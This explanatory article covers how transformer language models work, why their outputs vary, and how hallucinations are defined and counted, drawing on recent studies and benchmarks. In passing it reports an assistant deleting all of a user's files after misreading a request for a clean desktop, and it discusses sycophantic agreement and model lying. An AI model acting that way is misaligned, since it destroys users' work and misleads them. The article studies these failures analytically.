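# Hallucination, misread instructions and the limits of transformer language models

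## How a transformer language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant, and most people use it through a chat product such as ChatGPT. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. These models now solve competition mathematics problems, but they also state falsehoods with confidence, drop parts of a request and fail on questions that look easy. Users often cannot tell beforehand which answers will be bad. Researchers disagree about how much these failures come from the transformer itself and how much from the way companies train and deploy it.

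This section uses a question about an obscure birthday as its example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

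### From text to tokens

Before the network runs, a program cuts the question into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which is cut into D/EEP/SEE/K rather than into single letters. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the English–German system of 2017. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the basic 2017 model, each vector had 512 numbers, and the model added a second vector to mark the token's place in the sequence, because nothing else in the design represented word order.

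### Attention and the stacked layers

At this point the vector for "born" holds no information about who was born. Attention is the operation that brings it in. From each token's vector an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others by dot product (multiply matching entries, add up the results), and the comparison yields a score for each pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

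$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The output for the token is then the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the number of entries in a key,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

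Take the three words "Kalai was born", treat each as one token, and work out the new vector for "born". Suppose keys have four entries, so that $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and suppose the dot products of the query for "born" with the keys for "Kalai", "was" and "born" are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

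$$0.67\,(1,0) + 0.09\,(0,1) + 0.24\,(1,1) = (0.91,\ 0.33)$$

Two thirds of the new vector for "born" comes from "Kalai". These numbers are invented. In a real model, training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values but does not change the formula.

Text-generating models use a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. Softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, so "was" can draw on "Kalai" and on itself but not on "born". Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses some resolution. To counteract this, they ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

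After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. These two steps make up a layer, and the model stacks layers so that each works on the output of the one below. One run through the whole stack, from input to next token, is called a pass. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls the use of next-token training and of transformers with masked attention "remarkably consistent across most major models", but attention itself has changed more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in which three of every four layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes a larger departure in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model with downloadable weights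 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a mechanism that needs less computation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that in the earlier K3 this mechanism carries a summary of fixed size forward instead of attending to every earlier token. The other 24 layers in K3.1 Pro attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions, which a learned component selects. So a theorem about softmax attention over all earlier tokens does not automatically apply to every model people now call a transformer.

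### From scores to a reply

The top layer leaves a vector at the last position of the question. The model multiplies it by one more learned matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this step as

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid \text{text so far}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is that final vector and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The network's own work ends with this list of probabilities. Something still has to pick a token, and as *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out, the usual choices are to take the most probable one or to draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

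Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could start the date, "03", "15" and "01", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "03" rises to 87% at $T=0.5$ and falls to 51% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to choosing the highest-scoring token. When the probability is spread over many dates, one would expect sampling to produce three different dates in three attempts. A lower temperature would have made the replies agree with each other without making them correct.

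The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. It chooses "03" first, so the passes that produce the month have "03" in their input. "I don't know" is another possible continuation with its own probability, and the model abstains only if the software samples that continuation.

### The context window and the messages in it

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Anything outside it has no effect on the answer. Olmo 3 has a window of about 65,000 tokens, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives one million for Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company intends its models to behave, says that ChatGPT shortens conversations that outgrow the window, favouring the newest and most relevant material. It adds that the user may not be aware of this.

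The context window usually contains more than the user's question. OpenAI's format is a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing, who may never see the other two. (Many other products use "system message" for the developer's instructions as well.) When instructions conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages. Text from a web page or a program has no authority by default.

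The software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the attention formula gives one message priority over another. A model prioritizes a system message only because it was trained to respond to labels that mark who wrote each part. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its released models do not yet fully behave as it describes.

### Pretraining and calibration

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, and its product is called a base model. The network reads real text and, at every position, assigns probabilities to the next token. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

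$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is 0.40 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.67, and 2.41 if that probability is 0.09. If a certain opening continues one way in seven documents out of ten, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 70%. Pretraining therefore fits the model to the distribution of text, and the model learns facts to the extent that they appear often enough in that text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents.

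Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with weather forecasting, following the statistician Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that assigned a probability of 1/365 to every possible birthday would be calibrated, but a date sampled from it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

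Pretraining tends to make a model at least roughly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a short derivation of why. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the statements it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training should already have made that correction if the model is flexible enough. The 2023 GPT-4 measurements they reprint fit this explanation. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning then made it less so.

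### Post-training, reasoning traces and tools

A base model continues text. If asked for a person's birthday, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages, which Olmo 3 follows. The model first trains on worked examples of good responses. It then trains on pairs of better and worse answers and learns to favour the better one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check of a mathematical result or a piece of code.

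Post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially with relatively little computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, in which human raters preferred a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (learned weights) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the project's largest models, post-training used under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers have since put more into post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report roughly 9 days of post-training and 47 of pretraining for their 32-billion-parameter model, although calendar days measure computation only loosely.

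Reinforcement learning also made it routine for models to write a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. Some products hide the trace from the user. Since every token in the trace requires another pass through the model and becomes input to the next pass, a long trace gives the model far more computation than a direct reply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that habits such as checking its own work emerged during this kind of training, without human demonstrations of them. Türkoğlu reports that the R1-Zero version's score on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

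If an obscure fact, such as a person's birthday, is in neither the weights nor the context window, a model cannot recover it by working step by step, except by luck. On the same competition, Olmo 3.1 Think, which writes traces, scored 80.6%, while the previous generation's assistant of the same size, which does not, scored 4.6%. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many little-known subjects, the newer model scored 30.9% and the older one 37.2%. These results are consistent with this limit, but the two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces.

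A tool can give the model facts it lacks. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the model generates a message addressed to a program, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The surrounding software runs the program, appends the output to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. If the search finds Kalai's birthday, the date is now among the tokens that attention can draw on, and the model only has to copy it. The reply is then as good as the search result. Türkoğlu describes an early retrieval system, built by Lewis and colleagues, that used a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to name 70% of world leaders correctly for 2016, but only 4% for 2018. Swapping in a different copy changed the answers without retraining. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator when it came out in January 2025, but in OpenAI's October 2025 specification, tool calls are an ordinary part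 of a conversation.

### Architecture, training and product

A claim that language models "cannot" do something may be about the architecture, the training or the product. The architecture fixes the attention formula, the mask, the number of layers in a pass and the final softmax, which never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Training sets the weights, and so determines which facts the model can reproduce, which words attend to which, and how probable "I don't know" is after a question about an unfamiliar person. The product supplies the system message, the temperature, the tools and the rule for shortening long conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also distinguishes the model from the product, listing memory, custom instructions and monitoring as parts of the system outside the model.

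Letter counting shows why it matters to distinguish a limit of the transformer architecture from a limit of one model answering without a reasoning trace. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-V3 receives text as tokens, which hide the individual letters from the network, and further training does not change this. DeepSeek-R1 also receives tokens, but it spelled the word out in its reasoning trace and correctly counted one D, so the architecture did not prevent a correct answer. A product with a code interpreter could avoid the problem by running a one-line program.

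Kalai and colleagues say that their explanation of why base models produce false dates, such as wrong birthdays, applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, not only to transformers or models that predict the next word. If they are right, replacing the transformer would not fix the problem, but changing the training objective or the product might.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source at hand, as happened with 03-07. A model misreads an instruction when it does a different task from the one the person meant. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a clean desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Computational limits arise because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, which caps the work a model can do before it has to produce a token.

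## What it means for a model to be unpredictable

A model is unpredictable when a user cannot tell beforehand what it will output or which inputs it will fail on. This can happen in at least four ways. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and so can two prompts that mean the same thing. A model that solves a hard task may fail an easy one. A company can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. These problems have different causes, and a fix for one often doesn't help with the others.

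### The same prompt, different outputs

Most everyday variation comes from sampling, as with DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. Outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though this removes the random draw. Horace He explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* ("inference" means running a trained model).

A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even when it always picks the highest-scoring token, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Rounding means that the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A transformer adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and a server runs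 many users' requests through the model in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up those sums, and so the order in which it adds. When traffic on the server changes, the scores for the next token can therefore shift very slightly. This changes the choice of token only if the top two scores are almost equal, but every later token then depends on that choice, so the rest of the text can differ too.

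He found that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. This ruled out an older explanation, that the processor's many cores may finish their work in a different order each time. The server is deterministic given the full set of requests, but a user does not see or control other people's requests.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

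The remedy was to rewrite the operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical, but the software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second widely available inference program adopted the same approach.

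The Feynman example looks harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but small differences can matter more when a model writes a long reasoning trace. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to quite different traces and change the model's accuracy, and so can changing the number or version of the graphics processors. Temperature zero is also often unavailable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to test reasoning models at the providers' default settings because these models do not let users set the temperature.

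Outputs can vary greatly between runs even on a task that is mostly copying. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, gave eight open models documents whose rules were mostly marked and asked for a list of the rules and other parts. Each model received the same document two to five times. Every run returned the same set of items in only 35 of 127 combinations of model and document. Agreement between runs also varied by model. Two lists from Google's Gemma 3 12B shared on average 94% of all the items that appeared in either, against 39% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Sarkar did not separate the effect of sampling from that of rounding, so the study does not explain why the outputs varied.

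### The same request in different words

Before 2025, formatting alone could greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, kept the instructions and examples the same, and varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after the word "Answer". With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so users could not simply learn which formats were good.

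Newer models seem much steadier, at least on simple choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of winning 20 units of play money or a smaller sure amount, and varied that amount to find the point at which each model was indifferent. They then rephrased the offer, swapped the order of the options or changed the format of the reply. Across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the indifference point generally moved less with each generation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 it hardly moved at all. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its indifference point moved by about 1.5 units depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its table reports spreads, where a higher number means less stability.)

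Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value, which is the same under every wording. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks that have no such formula. Rabanser and colleagues tested harder tasks by having GPT-4o rewrite each one five times the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In simulated airline customer service, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On open-ended research questions, several lost a good deal. The researchers attribute this to the airline system allowing only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same action. On the open web, they argue, a different reading can lead the model to a different search, and the mistake then grows.

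### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

A language model that can solve hard problems may still fail at easy ones, which people tend not to expect. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was a leading model when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a broader study by Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, found that questions people considered easy were also easier for the models on average. But scaling up and further training had not produced any range of easy questions in which either the models made no errors or people reliably noticed them.

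The models in that study are now old, and recent evidence on this point is less direct. Rabanser and colleagues used GAIA, a set of research questions that people typically answer correctly more than 90% of the time, sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools needed. All 15 models did worse on the harder levels, so difficulty still predicts failure on average. These averages do not show how often a model solved a task at the hardest level and failed one at the easiest, which is what a user would want to know.

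In the same data, some models' results were least repeatable on the easy tasks and became steadily more repeatable as the tasks got harder, probably because these models failed the hardest tasks every time. This is a little surprising, since one might expect results to vary most at medium difficulty, where a model is neither sure to succeed nor sure to fail.

### The model behind the name

A model can change overnight, so what a user has learned about where it fails may no longer hold. Chen and colleagues documented an early case, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for such changes as an ordinary user would encounter them. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from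 −5 to +5 and to rate 15 imaginary reforms from 1 to 5.

To detect a change in a chatbot's answers, we need to know how much they vary without one. Two scores from the same chatbot, given identical prompts on the same day, differed on average by 0.27 to 0.55 points on the scale for presidential actions. From one day to the next they differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day.

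Claude Sonnet 5 stood out. When asked each day for its knowledge cutoff, it usually gave January 2026, but on six of the seven days from September 18 to 24 it gave the end of August. On those six days its comments were also about 16% longer, it rated the reforms as less important and less contested, and it scored presidential actions zero about twice as often. On September 22, the exception, it gave "January" again and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but here they changed together with its behaviour. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name on those six days. It was not the later Sonnet 5.5, which gave its cutoff as June 2026.

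On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5's scores moved toward zero and its confidence fell, although the knowledge cutoff it reported stayed the same. The cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, but there was also a difference between all days before the release and all days after it. Mistral's chatbot changed permanently on September 27, when the company moved the account to a new version of its product. Its comments became three to four times longer and its scores milder. Mistral had announced the move in its release notes, but the main change a user saw was a renamed option.

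Except for Mistral's chatbot, these shifts over 25 days were smaller than the differences between one company's chatbot and another's on the same day. Developers who build on a particular model may face a more drastic change, because providers can withdraw it. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the service he had used no longer offered four of the eight models.

### Two models that are wrong 10% of the time

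Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of questions right. The fixed model always fails on the same tenth of the questions, with the same wrong answer every time. The random model has a 10% chance of failing on any question, and each attempt is independent of the last. A benchmark that asks each question once gives both models about the same score. Asking each question five times separates them:

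| Share of questions answered correctly | Fixed model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| On all five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| On at least three attempts | 90% | 99.1% |
| On at least one attempt | 90% | 99.999% |

The obvious safeguard for the random model is to ask five times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. This doesn't help with the fixed model and may even do harm, since five matching answers look like confirmation. Users of the fixed model instead need to test which questions it fails, so they can send those to a tool, another model or a person. Rabanser and colleagues make the same comparison and argue that failures on an identifiable set of tasks are easier to guard against.

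Both safeguards have limits. A majority vote does not work for an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, because the agent cannot take the action five times and keep the most common result. A list of known failures is reliable only until the company changes the model.

Statisticians describe the difference between the two models in terms of bias and variance. Give each correct attempt a 1 and each wrong attempt a 0, and let $p$ be the share of attempts at a question that are correct. The average squared distance from a perfect score of 1 then splits into two parts:

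$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average. On the questions the fixed model fails, $p$ is 0, so the error is all bias. For the random model, $p$ is 0.9 on every question, and its error of 0.10 is the sum of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Averaging many attempts removes the variance and leaves the bias.

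### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this analysis to real models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting incoherently, which would appear as variance. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance:

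$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

The fixed model scores 0 on this measure and the random model scores 0.9. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so "variance" there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as the randomness of sampling.

The share of variance rose with the length of the reasoning trace or the number of actions, for every model and type of task. Harder questions lead to longer traces, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was still clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. By contrast, instructing a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced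 incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also tested the remedy for the random model by averaging groups of up to 32 answers, drawn from 320 o4-mini answers per science question. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias did not change.

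They take these results to mean that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion extrapolates far from tests of 2025 models on questions with known answers. The researchers also say that bias could dominate if developers train models on a badly specified goal.

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability in agents, which take actions with tools. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers found errors in 24.) For each task they computed $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The result is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks.

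They found that outcome consistency was low across all the models, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness to rewording and technical faults, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, shows that every model solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. In this respect, current agents resemble the random model more than the fixed one.

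The consistency score depends partly on accuracy. Over many runs the random model would score 0.64, which is the lowest score possible at 90% accuracy. At 50% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of only 20.5%, because the model mostly failed the same tasks each time. The university's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, which uses an earlier version of the tracker, lists a consistency of 0.42 for its successor, which was right twice as often, at 42.3%. Part of that drop could come from the change in accuracy alone, since a model that is right close to half the time has more room to vary.

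In *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology article about the study, the researchers accept in principle that unpredictability won't matter once models are accurate enough. But they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

### Would a deterministic model be predictable?

The deterministic software from Thinking Machines Lab makes outputs reproducible, which helps developers find faults and researchers check results, but randomness is only part of the problem. If the model's most probable biography of Feynman had contained a false date, the software would have produced that date all 1,000 times.

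The formatting experiments are a more direct test. For most of their results, Sclar and colleagues took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of sampling text. The choice of answer involved no randomness, yet changes in punctuation and spacing still changed accuracy on some tasks by more than 70 points. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, but people rarely send exactly the same input twice, since they ask new questions in their own words.

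The fixed model always gives the same answer to the same question, but it still has a 10% chance of getting a new question wrong, as the random model does. Testing helps predict which new questions it will get wrong only if the failures share something that distinguishes them from the other questions, such as being about the letters in a word.

When a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, the user can see that something is wrong. Removing randomness can take away that warning, because the model may then give the same wrong date every time. If the Qwen3 results hold more widely, asking again helps least with the errors that larger models still make on easy questions, because the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

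## What counts as a hallucination and how often it happens

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays are hallucinations on almost any definition. Other cases are less clear, and different ways of counting hallucinations give very different numbers for the same model. In late 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of 36 models on a leading benchmark, but it ranked last of ten models in a later audit of made-up references. The two studies gave the model different tasks and divided its errors by different totals.

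### False, unfaithful or unlearned

A statement can be false about the world, unsupported by a source the user supplied, or unsupported by the model's training data. It can have one of these faults without having all three.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks models short factual questions and checks their answers against authoritative publications, regardless of what the prompt or training data contained.

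The source matters more when someone asks for a summary or a translation. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with reality. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the agency rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false. If it had added that Merck makes the vaccine, that detail would be true but unfaithful, since the article never mentioned it. If the article had got the year wrong, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful but false. Users sometimes need this kind of summary, as when a lawyer wants a witness statement summarized with the witness's errors left in.

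Comparing a false statement with the training data shows whether the model failed to reproduce the data or the data itself was wrong. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training data passes this test, even though the myth is false. Outsiders cannot apply the test to most commercial models because the companies do not publish their training data. Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose training data is public.

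Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Cossio calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input, as the rejected vaccine does, and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data or reality. Older research on summarisation called any addition extrinsic if the source neither supported nor contradicted it, so the true remark about Merck would count as extrinsic. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reverses the terms, using "intrinsic" for conflict with the training data and "extrinsic" for departures from the input. The terms are therefore not much use unless writers also explain what they compared the output with.

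For most purposes, a statement presented as fact can be counted as a hallucination if it fails either of the first two tests.

### Errors that look similar

Outdated knowledge is the mildest error related to hallucination. A model whose training data ends before an election may name the previous president. The statement was once true and agrees with the training data, and adding a date would make it true again. The combined definition still counts it as a hallucination if the model presents it as current, but the remedy is more recent information.

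Arithmetic errors also fit the definition. A model that outputs 398 as the product of 17 and 24 has presented a falsehood as fact (the answer is 408). OpenAI used the word this broadly in 2023, applying it to both a tendency to invent facts and "a model's logical mistakes". It still helps to distinguish logical mistakes from invented facts, because a calculator can correct the multiplication but can't provide a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday.

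Sycophancy, or flattery, means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right date when asked neutrally but accepts a wrong date once the user insists on it. The second answer is false, so it counts as a hallucination by its content, but the cause is the user's stated opinion rather than missing knowledge. Asking the question with and without the opinion distinguishes the two causes.

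Lying means stating something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A model with no information about a person's birthday has no correct date to conceal, so a wrong date isn't evidence of a lie. It could be evidence of a lie if the correct date were in the model's input or reasoning trace and the reply contradicted it, although the model might simply have copied the date incorrectly.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because it implies that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, because they think language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They call it "soft bullshit" when there is no intention to mislead. One attraction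 of this view is that it covers true and false answers alike, since the same process generates both. It also fits pretraining, which rewards probable text rather than true text.

The strength of the argument depends on what "indifferent" means. A model may be indifferent in the sense that it has no motive to be accurate, but a thermometer has no such motive either, and people sensibly rely on it. The evidence is against models being indifferent in the sense that their outputs don't depend on what is true. For example, the GPT-4 base model's well-calibrated probabilities carried information about the truth. "Bullshitter" is therefore a reasonable description of the model, but it doesn't help much in predicting which answers will be wrong.

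### Hard cases

A model that picks a birthday at random will occasionally be right. Its answer is then true, so it isn't a hallucination, although the user had no good reason to trust it. Benchmarks also count lucky guesses as correct, because they grade only the answer. Such guesses are rare when the questions ask for exact names and numbers, but a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options has a one in four chance of being right.

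Asking a model the same question more than once can expose some guesses. Naser sent each request for references to a model three times. References that appeared in only one of the three replies matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. A repeated answer can still be wrong, since some models give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose a model correctly writes that smoking causes lung cancer but cites a paper that does not exist. The citation is a second claim, that the paper exists and supports the first claim, and this second claim is a hallucination. A grader who checks only the medical claim would miss it. A model can also cite a real paper that does not contain the claim attached to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this error more common than invented papers and much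 harder to detect.

Fiction that a user requests is not hallucination, because the model doesn't present it as fact. But if the user asks whether a street in the story really exists and the model wrongly says it does, that answer is a hallucination.

A summary of a file that never loaded is a hallucination even if parts of it turn out to be true, because the model has no source for any of it. The reply also implies that the model read the file. In 2023, for example, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint that it could not open. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The real complaint had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in an American court and lost in May 2025.

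### The same answers, different rates

In most published hallucination rates, the denominator matters as much as the number of hallucinations. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, illustrates this because it reports several measures for the same answers.

Its questions have short, exact answers that normally only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader records the question as not attempted. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, Jackson and colleagues define

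$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out every question the model answered correctly.

The current leaderboard is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it at its highest effort setting, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is much higher, about 57%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

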